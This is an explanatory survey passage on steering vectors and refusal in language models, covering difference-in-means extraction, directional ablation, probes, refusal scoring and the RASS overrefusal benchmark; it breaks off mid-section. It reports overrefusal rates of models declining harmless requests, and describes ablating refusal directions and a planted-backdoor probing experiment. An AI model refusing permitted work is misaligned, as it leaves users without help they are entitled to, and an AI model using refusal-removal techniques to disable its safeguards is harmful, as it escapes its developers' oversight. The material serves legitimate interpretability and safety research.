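# Steering vectors as a tool for locating safety decision boundaries in language models

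## What is a safety decision boundary in a language model?

A safety decision boundary is the dividing line between the requests that a language model refuses and those it answers. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*. They hypothesized that chat models have a boundary between safe and unsafe prompts, just as deep networks that classify inputs have boundaries between classes. Under this hypothesis, a jailbreak is a harmful prompt that lands on the safe side. Overrefusal is the opposite error, in which the model refuses a harmless request.

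Researchers look for the boundary with steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations. Adding a steering vector to the activations changes the model's behaviour, for example from answering a request to refusing it. Even when adding a vector turns an answer into a refusal, the model's own decision may not depend on that direction. Whether it does depends partly on which boundary is meant, because the term "safety decision boundary" covers several.

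### From a prompt to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and one can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, this space has 4,096 dimensions. Llama is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and inspect or alter its activations. Most published work on steering uses open-weight models.

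Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's activation separately. Both add their output to what is already there. If $h_\ell$ is a token's activation after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum after the attention step. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. The software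 picks one, appends it to the text, and the process starts again.

Before a chat model receives a request, software wraps it in a chat template, which adds a marker before the request to open the user's turn and a few tokens after it to end the user's turn and open the assistant's. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call these closing tokens the post-instruction tokens and focus on the activations there because they are the last positions before the reply. The closing tokens are identical for every request, so any difference between their activations on two prompts must come, through attention, from the text before them.

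### Refusal training and its errors

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models to learn a "refusal boundary", complying fully or refusing outright according to the user's apparent intent. A request can be harmful or harmless, and the model can comply or refuse, so there are four possible outcomes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) sorts its test instructions into the same four groups.

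| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Intended refusal | Unsafe answer |
| Harmless request | Overrefusal | Intended answer |

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. In one case of overrefusal, Llama-3-8B declined to give a user guidance on building a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech. On OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless prompts that look risky, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the harmful ones, a figure that papers on jailbreaks call the attack success rate. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors (0.80% and 0.16%),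 and Airavata-7B had high rates of both (40.70% and 11.70%).

Across the 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). If the models all ranked requests by harm in the same way and differed only in how harmful a request had to be before they refused it, models that made more of one error would make less of the other. So the models probably differ in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart, and errors can come from the shape of a boundary as well as its position.

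Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse safe ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate on those requests from 9.47% to 84.75%, but it also raised the rate on the safe prompts of XSTest, a test for overrefusal, from 2% to 74%.

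The table leaves out replies that help only a little. Yuan and colleagues give an example of why OpenAI wanted such replies. The model o3 received two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the one whose wording pointed more openly to misuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward that multiplies the helpfulness of the output by its safety, and taught the model a middle course of giving high-level guidance without operational detail. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) found that Claude and GPT models often refuse one part of a request and help with another, whereas Llama 3.1 405B tends to either refuse or help. The study scored how well models predict their own refusals, and counting partial refusals as refusals changed the scores of the Claude and GPT models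 by 15 to 32 percentage points and Llama's by 0.3. A boundary with only two sides, helping and refusing, describes Llama better than it describes the Claude and GPT models.

### The boundary among prompts

Asking where a language model decides to refuse can mean asking which requests lie on the line between refusal and compliance, which surface in activation space separates the two, or which tokens and layers produce the decision. Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others.

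López-Ávila and colleagues define the developer's policy as a function that equals 1 for every prompt the model should refuse and 0 for every other prompt. They describe the model's behaviour as a refusal probability between 0 and 1. The policy and the model therefore each have a boundary, and errors are the prompts that fall between the two. To sample the policy's boundary, the team wrote pairs of prompts on the same topic that differ only in intent. Training on such pairs cut refusals on the harmless halves of 1,539 held-out pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, but refusals on the harmful halves also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

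The model's line runs through the prompts where refusal is as likely as not:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Computing the left-hand side is less simple than it looks, because a refusal is a string of tokens and there are many ways to word one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed list $S$ of refusal phrases, each the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

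$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The answer then depends on the list, because a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases counts as compliance, and the entry "No," also matches honest replies to harmless yes-or-no questions. Another measure takes less compute because it uses only the first token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the probability of "I" for Llama-3.1-8B, and of "I" or "As" for Qwen3-8B. On a benchmark of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the large majority of refusals began with those tokens, and almost no compliant answers did.

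The boundary also depends on how the software samples tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. Temperature zero can sharpen the boundary, but it can also move it away from the point where the model refuses half the time under ordinary sampling. Refusals by Llama-3.1-8B nearly all begin with "I", while its other answers begin with "The" (31.2%), "To" (28.2%) and many other tokens. Suppose "I" has a probability of 0.4 on some prompt and the other tokens share the remaining 0.6 in those proportions. "I" is still the most likely token, so the model refuses every time at temperature zero, though it would comply more than half the time under ordinary sampling.

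Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) across these runs. Not every change was from refusal to compliance, and some were noise. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding and inconsistency in the model that assigned the labels. Instability varied by subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable by Larsen's threshold, but none of the self-harm requests were.

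Gondil, by contrast, reports an apparently sharp boundary, but the evidence for it is weak. Gondil put three wordings of each of 300 requests to four large models and found that at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Three trials can only give rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so almost no requests could fall in that range. The number of requests with mixed results is more informative, and it ranged from 18 for Llama 3.1 405B to 75 for GPT-5.2. Larsen's 20 samples per prompt give better estimates, but the standard error near a 50% refusal rate is still about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 takes 100 samples.

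Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply, also complicate the halfway point. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled several chains of thought for each prompt in four open-weight models, and several replies for each chain. For some prompts, the outcome varied widely between chains but hardly at all between replies that followed the same chain. A model can refuse such a prompt half the time without ever being evenly balanced when it replies, because some chains almost always lead to refusal and the others almost always lead to an answer.

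### The boundary among activations

Describing a surface in activation space requires some idea of how activations carry meaning. Researchers usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction. As Barez and colleagues formulate it, adding the direction $\phi$ to an activation $h$ should shift behaviour towards the concept, and the projection $\phi^\top h$ should measure roughly how strongly the concept is present. A weaker version of the hypothesis covers only some concepts, while a strong version covers all of them, so that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions.

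The weaker version of the hypothesis has decent support. Simple classifiers can detect many properties from activations using a single direction, and pushing activations along a single direction changes behaviour in predictable ways. Well-documented counterexamples include concepts spread over several interacting subspaces, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also warn that finding a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing does not show that the model represents refusal in that direction alone.

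If the hypothesis holds for refusal, the boundary takes a simple form. The log-odds of refusal are then $w^\top h + b$ for some direction $w$ and constant $b$, and the points where refusal is as likely as not satisfy

$$w^\top h + b = 0.$$

This boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to $w$. Each layer and token position has its own activations and so its own boundary. Pan and colleagues took the activations at the last layer and final token, reduced them to two dimensions, and used the gaps between clusters of harmful, harmless and overrefused prompts to locate the boundary. This reduction discards nearly all the directions in the space, and a visible gap is not necessarily where the model's reply changes.

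A boundary surface also does not identify the layers or tokens at which the model computed the decision. The residual stream is a running sum, so a distinction that layer 10 writes may still be visible at layer 30. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a chat model without a chain of thought must make any decision to refuse before the first token of its reply. That decision could still occur at any layer and any token of the prompt. In a reasoning model, it could also occur anywhere in the chain of thought.

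### A probe's line and the model's line

The quickest way to get a dividing surface is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Researchers record the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then fit a $w$ and a $b$ that separate the two groups. The resulting boundary is often very accurate, but it may not be the one the model uses.

A two-dimensional example shows how a probe's boundary can differ from the model's. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of an activation is positive and ignores the second, which happens to record politeness. Suppose also that the harmful prompts in the probe's training set are mostly blunt commands and the harmless ones mostly polite questions. Both coordinates then help the probe separate the prompts, so it will probably put weight on both, which makes its boundary diagonal while the model's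 is vertical. The probe scores perfectly on prompts like those it was trained on, but it classes a politely worded harmful question as harmless, while the model refuses it. A probe trained on "harmful" and "harmless" labels also learns the labeller's boundary, which disagrees with the model's behaviour on overrefused prompts.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks encode linguistic properties their task does not require. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a planted backdoor, a harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. A direction fitted to examples containing neither the trigger nor the behaviour still picked out the triggered prompts almost perfectly. MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation was that the activations for triggered and untriggered prompts lay so far apart that many directions would have separated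 them. Clean separation is therefore useful for detecting triggered prompts, but it is weak evidence that the model relies on the direction that produces it.

One of the two main checks is a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and compare its accuracy with its accuracy on the real ones. A small gap suggests that the probe is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. A large gap shows that the information is in the activation, but not whether later layers use it.

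The other check is to intervene. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) distinguishes between information that one can extract from a representation and information that influences behaviour. It tests for influence by removing a property from the activations and observing the model's behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the model was probably using the information, provided the removal did not damage anything else. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Adding a steering vector is a similar intervention that adds a property rather than removing one.

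## How are steering vectors extracted and applied?

Researchers extract most steering vectors for refusal by averaging a model's activations on one set of prompts and subtracting the average on a contrasting set. They apply the vector by adding it to the activations while the model processes a new prompt. What they can learn about the decision boundary depends mainly on which prompts they contrast and what they count as a refusal.

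### From one sentence to hundreds of pairs

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for vectors that would each make a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 produce one chosen sentence. They started each vector at random values and used gradient descent to adjust it step by step so that the sentence became more probable, while keeping the model's own parameters fixed. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 of 12 reproduced their sentences almost perfectly, whereas vectors added just before the output mostly failed. They then averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences and used the difference between the two averages to change sentiment. At a strength of 2, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant." At 1.5, the model kept repeating "bitter taste".

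In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues extracted steering vectors without the gradient descent used in earlier work. They ran a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they steered GPT-2-XL at the best layer with a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, it mentioned weddings in over 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without steering.

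Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's captures every difference between the two prompts, including unintended ones. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging the differences over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question followed by either "A" or "B", where one letter stood for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the refusing option had an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the refusal vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. The effect on free-form answers is less clear. Panickssery and colleagues report that GPT-4's ratings of these answers moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviours they tested, but Arditi and colleagues describe the refusal vector as ineffective in long replies.

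In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used similar contrasts both to detect concepts such as honesty and harmlessness in activations and to control them. They also set out what experiments would have to show to establish that a direction causes a behaviour.

### Computing and choosing a vector

Many later studies of refusal follow the procedure of Arditi and colleagues. It starts with 128 harmful instructions from public benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, plus 32 more of each for validation. For each layer and each post-instruction token, the difference in means is

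$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at that layer and token when the model processes prompt $x$. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate vectors.

Arditi and colleagues use the validation prompts to choose among the candidates. A good candidate makes the model refuse harmless requests when added, and removing it weakens refusal of harmful requests while having little effect on harmless ones. To save compute, they measure refusal by the log-odds that the first token of the reply is one that usually opens a refusal. They exclude the last fifth of the layers, because a vector there could work just by changing the probability of particular words, such as "I". In the 13 models they studied, the chosen vectors came from between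 about a quarter and just over three-quarters of the way through the network, and nine came from the last token before the reply.

Arditi and colleagues also used this first-token measure to filter the validation and test prompts. They dropped harmful prompts that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless prompts that it seemed likely to refuse. This gives a cleaner test of whether a vector works, but it removes the prompts that the model would probably handle wrongly, which are among the most informative about where its decision boundary lies.

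Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, choose the vector using the model's activations rather than its output. They add each candidate to harmless prompts and use cosine similarity to measure how closely the resulting activations resemble those of harmful prompts. They also remove it from harmful prompts and compare the result with the activations of harmless ones. They then select the candidate with the highest total similarity. Steering with these vectors worked about as well as with vectors chosen from the output, and the method can handle models that refuse in unusual words. However, a vector scores well partly by making the activations of harmless prompts resemble those of harmful ones, which may not be the same as making the model refuse.

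The choice of layer matters for every kind of steering vector. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) repeats the search over every layer in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects at layer 13 and adjacent layers in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. In the 7B model, the activations for refusing and complying answers formed visibly separate clusters at layer 10 but not at layer 9. This abrupt change suggests that earlier layers had not yet computed the information needed for the vector.

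### Adding the vector

To steer, researchers replace the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha r,$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Practice varies as to which tokens receive the vector. Arditi and colleagues add it at every token but at only one layer, whereas Panickssery and colleagues add it only to tokens after the user's prompt. The second choice leaves the model's processing of the request untouched, so any effect has to come from the reply stage.

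Suppose activations have only two dimensions. Two harmful prompts have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two harmless prompts have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The harmful mean is (4, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 1), so the difference in means is (3, 0). Adding half of it to the harmless activation (1, 2) gives

$$(1, 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3, 0) = (2.5,\, 2).$$

The first coordinate is now halfway between the two means, and the second has not changed. Whether the model now refuses depends on where its boundary lies. If it refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2, it will refuse this prompt. If the threshold is 3, it will still comply, and the strength would have to exceed two-thirds for it to refuse.

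Adding this vector at a strength of 1 moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one. Many studies rescale their vectors or obtain them in other ways, so a strength of 1 may change activations much more in one study than in another. Panickssery and colleagues limited the strengths they used because larger ones made the text worse, as rated by both GPT-4 and human readers.

Plain addition moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it started. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes the method on these grounds, since the result depends on how much of the behaviour was already present. The alternative is affine concept editing, which, as Siu and colleagues describe it, first resets the part of the activation along $r$ to its average on harmless prompts and then adds $\alpha r$:

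$$h' = h - \mathrm{proj}_r(h) + \mathrm{proj}_r(\nu) + \alpha r.$$

Here $\nu$ is the harmless mean and $\mathrm{proj}_r$ gives the part of a vector along $r$. In the example, plain addition at half strength moves (1, 2) to (2.5, 2) and (3, 1) to (4.5, 1). Affine editing gives both a first coordinate of 2.5. In a search for a boundary, the strength therefore measures how far a prompt moved under plain addition, but its final position along $r$ under affine editing.

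### Other ways to find a direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou and colleagues apply it to the differences between paired activations. They take the first component as their "reading vector" and usually need only 5 to 128 examples.

PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, which can remove the direction the researcher is looking for. If the example's activations are paired so that the differences are (2, 1) and (4, −1), their average is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the first component points along (1, −1). If the harmless prompts swap partners, it points along (1, 1) instead, although the difference in means is still (3, 0). For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by reversing the sign of every second difference, so that subtracting the average does not remove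 the part the differences share. In the example, this recovers the direction of (3, 0). Singular value decomposition (SVD), a closely related method, does not require subtracting the average, and its first direction in the example is within about six degrees of (3, 0).

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared PCA and SVD with K-means, which groups the differences into clusters and uses the centre of each as a direction. With one cluster, K-means gives the ordinary difference in means. All three methods controlled safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B, but only SVD and K-means did so effectively in Llama-3.1-8B. A plausible reason for PCA's weaker result is that it subtracts the average.

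These methods can also return several directions at once, which together span a subspace. If the rows of a matrix $V$ are the $k$ directions, steering becomes

$$h' = h + V^\top \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is now a list of $k$ strengths. A subspace can capture variation that a single vector misses. It also gives the researcher more strengths to tune, and a larger subspace is more likely to include directions that the model uses for something else.

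A third approach returns to gradient descent and learns the vector from replies. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, trained vectors with two objectives. Next-token prediction looks for the vector $v$ that makes a set of desired replies most probable:

$$\min_v \; -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t};\; h + \alpha v).$$

Preference optimisation uses two replies to each prompt, one refusing and one complying, and trains the vector to make the desired reply more probable relative to the other. Both objectives target the model's output directly, whereas a difference in means describes the activations and affects the output only if the model uses that difference.

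All three vectors induced refusal about equally well. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered 99% of harmless prompts. It answered none with the difference-in-means or preference-optimisation vector added, and 3% with the next-token-prediction vector. Llama 3.2 3B went from answering every prompt to answering 3% with the difference-in-means vector and none with either learned vector. The vectors were not very alike, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. They were also not found independently, because Cheng and colleagues trained the learned vectors at the layer that had suited the difference-in-means vector and used that vector to produce some of the training replies.

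### What each contrast captures

The vector reflects every consistent difference between the two sets of examples, regardless of the extraction method. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in harmfulness, in whether the model refuses them, in subject and often in tone. The difference between their mean activations could therefore represent that an instruction is harmful, that the model is about to refuse, or both.

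Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, keep harmfulness roughly constant by comparing only harmful prompts. Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they subtract the mean activation on prompts the model answered from the mean on prompts it refused. This comes closer to a contrast across the model's own boundary, although the prompts it answers may be milder or better disguised than those it refuses. Harmful prompts that a model answers can also be hard to find. At the rate Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, collecting 128 of them would take more than 40,000 harmful prompts.

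Wang and colleagues took 200 harmless queries, had a model write a refusing and an affirmative reply to each, and recorded the activation at the end of each query-reply pair. Using the same queries for both kinds of reply removes differences between requests. But by the end of a reply the model has already written its refusal, so the vector may capture the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse.

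A vector extracted from one contrast does not necessarily control refusal in general. Directions from the harmful–harmless contrast controlled refusals of harmful requests, but removing them did little to stop refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything. Directions from the reply contrast did not reliably control refusal, even when Wang and colleagues used five of them.

In the multiple-choice contrast of Panickssery and colleagues, the two activations in a pair differ in the answer letter, "A" or "B", whatever the question. This difference averages out of the steering vector only if each letter stands for refusal about equally often.

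Contrasts can also separate different ways of refusing. Kwon and colleagues had models answer the same harmful requests either with a bare refusal or with a refusal that gave a reason and suggested a safe alternative. They subtracted the mean activation for the bare refusals from the mean for the explained ones, then removed the component along their refusal vector. The remaining vector is meant to make refusals more constructive without weakening them.

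### Testing sufficiency and necessity

If adding a vector makes a model refuse harmless requests that it would otherwise answer, the vector is sufficient for refusal under those conditions. Directional ablation tests whether a direction is necessary for refusal by removing the part of each activation that lies along it. Arditi and colleagues report that a single direction passed both tests in each of the 13 models they studied.

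Adding a direction and ablating it can give different results. If the model normally refuses through another mechanism, adding a direction might trigger refusal even though ablating it would change little. Refusal might also depend on a direction that cannot produce it alone, perhaps because later layers also require another signal. Zou and colleagues propose a stricter test of sufficiency, modelled on rescue experiments in genetics. Researchers first remove a concept from the model completely, then restore only the activity they have identified and measure how much of the behaviour returns. An ordinary addition experiment leaves everything else in place, so other parts of the model may contribute to the effect.

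Both tests can appear to succeed when the intervention has only broken the model, because a strong enough intervention produces garbled text, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore count an intervention as successful only if the reply shows the intended change and is coherent. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating three or five directions reduced coherence and lowered the score. A score based only on the absence of refusal could have counted the same incoherent replies as successes.

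Siu and colleagues point out a further problem with ablation. It sets the part of the activation along the direction to zero, which may not be a neutral value. In the two-dimensional example, ablating the direction of (3, 0) turns the harmful activation (5, 1) into (0, 1), although the harmless prompts have a first coordinate of 1. The result is unlike the activations of either group. If the model's behaviour changes, the cause may be the loss of the harmful signal or the unusual value that replaced it. Affine editing at a strength of zero instead gives (1, 1), the harmless mean.

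### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Every test above requires a way to tell refusals from answers. The simplest is to search the reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues use a list of 12, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of them. This method is fast and easy to repeat, but it misclassifies some replies in both directions. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B explained that the evidence shows the opposite, but the reply counted as compliance because it contained no listed phrase. In another case, Qwen 72B began with a refusal and then gave harmful help, and the reply counted as a refusal.

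Checking only the first token of a reply is a less reliable way to detect refusal. Siu and colleagues note that if "I" is taken as the sign of a refusal, "I can do that!" counts as one and "Here's why I cannot help" does not. The method suits a quick comparison of 160 candidate vectors better than a final measurement. It could also favour vectors that change how a reply begins without changing what follows.

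The main alternative is to have another language model judge the reply. Arditi and colleagues use Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained to label content as safe or unsafe. It catches harmful help that follows an apology, but it measures harm, not refusal. When a steered Gemma 7B responded to a request for weapon instructions with a harmless household recipe, the judge labelled the reply safe, although the model had not refused. This kind of judge is little use on harmless requests, because a refusal and a helpful answer are both safe. Cheng and colleagues therefore use phrase matching for harmless prompts and Llama Guard 2 for harmful ones, so their "attack success rate" means the absence of a stock phrase for harmless prompts and the presence of unsafe content for harmful ones.

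Wang and colleagues instead use a general-purpose model, Qwen3.8-27B, as a judge. They give it a description of refusal, and it labels each reply as refusing, not refusing or invalid. Such a judge can detect refusals with unfamiliar wording, but its labels depend on the description. Judges can also be inconsistent, as they were in Larsen's tests.

Arditi and colleagues generate one reply per prompt at temperature zero, and Wang and colleagues generate three at temperature 0.6. That is too few replies in both cases to estimate the probability that a model will refuse a particular prompt.

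Scoring methods disagree most on replies that refuse one part of a request and help with another. Phrase matching counts such a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock refusal phrase, while a safety judge assesses only whether the help was harmful. A judge given a yes-or-no description of refusal must apply one label to the whole reply. Kwon and colleagues use GPT-4o to record refusals and alternatives separately, along with the share of replies that contain both. They also check whether the alternatives are safe.

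## Can a steering vector find the prompts that lie near the boundary?

A steering vector can find harmless prompts that some models are much more likely to refuse. It is less certain that those prompts lie near the safety decision boundary, because a model may be far from answering a prompt it refuses. The main attempt to find prompts near the boundary is RASS (Representation-Aware Safety Sampling), which Pan and colleagues built to identify overrefused prompts from a model's activations. Other researchers set a threshold along a direction and decide whether to steer the model based on where a prompt falls relative to it.

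### How RASS selects prompts

The usual way to find overrefused prompts is to write many harmless requests that look risky, collect a full reply to each, and have a judge label the refusals. RASS is meant to avoid most of this work by having the model read each candidate once without writing a reply.

Mixtral 8×7B, an open-weight model, generates the candidate prompts. It first writes openly harmful requests in seven languages and 12 categories, then rewrites each one as five requests that sound risky but should be safe. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o filter out any rewrites that are still harmful.

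Pan and colleagues then need examples of overrefusal to serve as reference points, which they call anchors. They put the rewritten prompts to six models from the Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 families and keep those that enough of the six refuse. Taking ten from each category gives 120 overrefused anchors per language, which they contrast with 120 harmful ones. The vector is a difference in means, computed after PCA has reduced the activations to a few dimensions:

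$$v = \frac{1}{120}\left[\sum_{x \in A_{\text{over}}} g(h(x)) \;-\; \sum_{x \in A_{\text{harm}}} g(h(x))\right].$$

Here $h(x)$ is the target model's activation on prompt $x$, $g$ is the PCA reduction, and $A_{\text{over}}$ and $A_{\text{harm}}$ are the two sets of anchors. After rescaling $v$ to length 1, they score each remaining candidate by the cosine similarity between $v$ and the line that runs to the candidate from the average harmful anchor $m$:

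$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{\left(g(h(x)) - m\right)^\top v}{\lVert g(h(x)) - m \rVert}.$$

A high score means the candidate differs from harmful prompts in the same direction as the overrefused anchors do. The 100 highest-scoring candidates for each language and category, 8,400 in all, make up the MORBench benchmark.

### What the selected prompts do

In English, every model Pan and colleagues tested refused a larger share of the MORBench prompts than of the unselected pool, but the increase varied greatly between models.

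| Model | Refusals, unselected pool | Refusals, MORBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 5.7% | 32.8% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.5% | 4.3% |

The large effects are all in Llama 2, a 2023 family known for refusing too much. The newer Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout refused fewer than 1% of the English prompts even after selection.

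Selection also had much less effect in other languages. LLaMA2-7B refused 16% of the Japanese MORBench prompts, 8% of the French, 6% of the Chinese and 1% of the Italian. For LLaMA2-13B, selection raised refusals from 3% to 9% in German and left them at 3% in Italian. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model's boundary is more conservative in languages where safety data is scarce. That could explain why Llama 2 refuses more in Japanese than in Italian, but not why it refuses most in English, which makes up about 90% of its training text. Some of the variation may also come from differences between the prompts Mixtral wrote in each language.

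### Are these prompts near the boundary?

The jump from 6% to 61% shows that the score helps predict which prompts LLaMA2-7B refuses. Pan and colleagues also conclude that the selected prompts lie close to the safety decision boundary, but their evidence for this is much weaker.

Testing whether prompts lie near the boundary means sampling many replies to each one and looking for refusal rates near 50%. Pan and colleagues generated replies at temperature zero and reported the share of prompts refused. A share of 61% could mean that most prompts are near the boundary, or that the model consistently refuses 61% of them and consistently answers the rest. By their measure, a selection method would score best if the model refused every prompt the method chose, even if all of those prompts were far from the boundary.

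The score itself cannot measure closeness, because it depends on direction and ignores distance. Suppose the average harmful anchor is at (0, 0), the vector is (1, 0), and the overrefused anchors are centred on (1, 0). A plainly harmless prompt at (3, 0.3) scores

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.995,$$

while a prompt at (1, 0.4), much closer to the overrefused anchors, scores only 0.93. A prompt at (0.1, 0) gets a perfect 1, although it has barely left the harmful anchors. Measuring distance requires a boundary to measure from. For a flat boundary $w^\top h + b = 0$, the distance is $|w^\top h + b| / \lVert w \rVert$, and RASS has nothing corresponding to $b$.

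The score can still be useful if ordinary harmless prompts lie in a different direction from the overrefused ones. If the harmless prompts in the example were centred on (3, 3), they would score about 0.71 and RASS would rank them low. This is probably close to what happens in English for Llama 2. The ranking would then work by finding prompts that resemble known overrefusals, and three of the six models used to choose those overrefusals were the Llama 2 models in the table. Pan and colleagues compared their selection only with the unselected pool. Ranking the same candidates by how closely their wording resembles the anchors would show whether using activations improves the selection.

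The other evidence that the selected prompts lie near the boundary is a set of two-dimensional plots, in which they appear between the harmless and harmful clusters. The plots and the score both use PCA-reduced activations, so prompts selected by the score will tend to gather in one part of the plots. Pan and colleagues also did not add the vector to an activation to test whether crossing the gap between the clusters turned an answer into a refusal.

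*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) comes closer to measuring distance. It uses GPT-4o to remove the openly harmful wording from harmful safety-training prompts, leaving phrases that are harmless by themselves, called "refusal triggers". Harmless requests that the model refused had activations closer to these triggers than those it answered. This supports the idea that overrefusal depends on resemblance to the training prompts, but it is again distance from a set of examples, not from the point where the model changes its reply.

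RASS also uses one vector per language for all 12 categories. *ProSafePrune* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate overrefusal direction for each of ten categories and compared each with the direction for all ten combined. The cosine similarities were 0.67 to 0.73 for hate, violence and privacy, but −0.55 to −0.65 for the other seven. If the same is true of the RASS vectors, a single ranking could order prompts well in some categories and in reverse in others.

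Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a linear separation that may not hold for every boundary, and suggest trying nonlinear methods. They also note that it needs access to a model's activations, leaves out languages with little training data, and does not cover jailbreaks.

### Training on the selected prompts

If the selected prompts are the hardest for a model to classify, training on them should reduce overrefusal more than training on random prompts. Pan and colleagues tested this by training models with direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4o's replies as the preferred responses and each model's own replies as the rejected ones.

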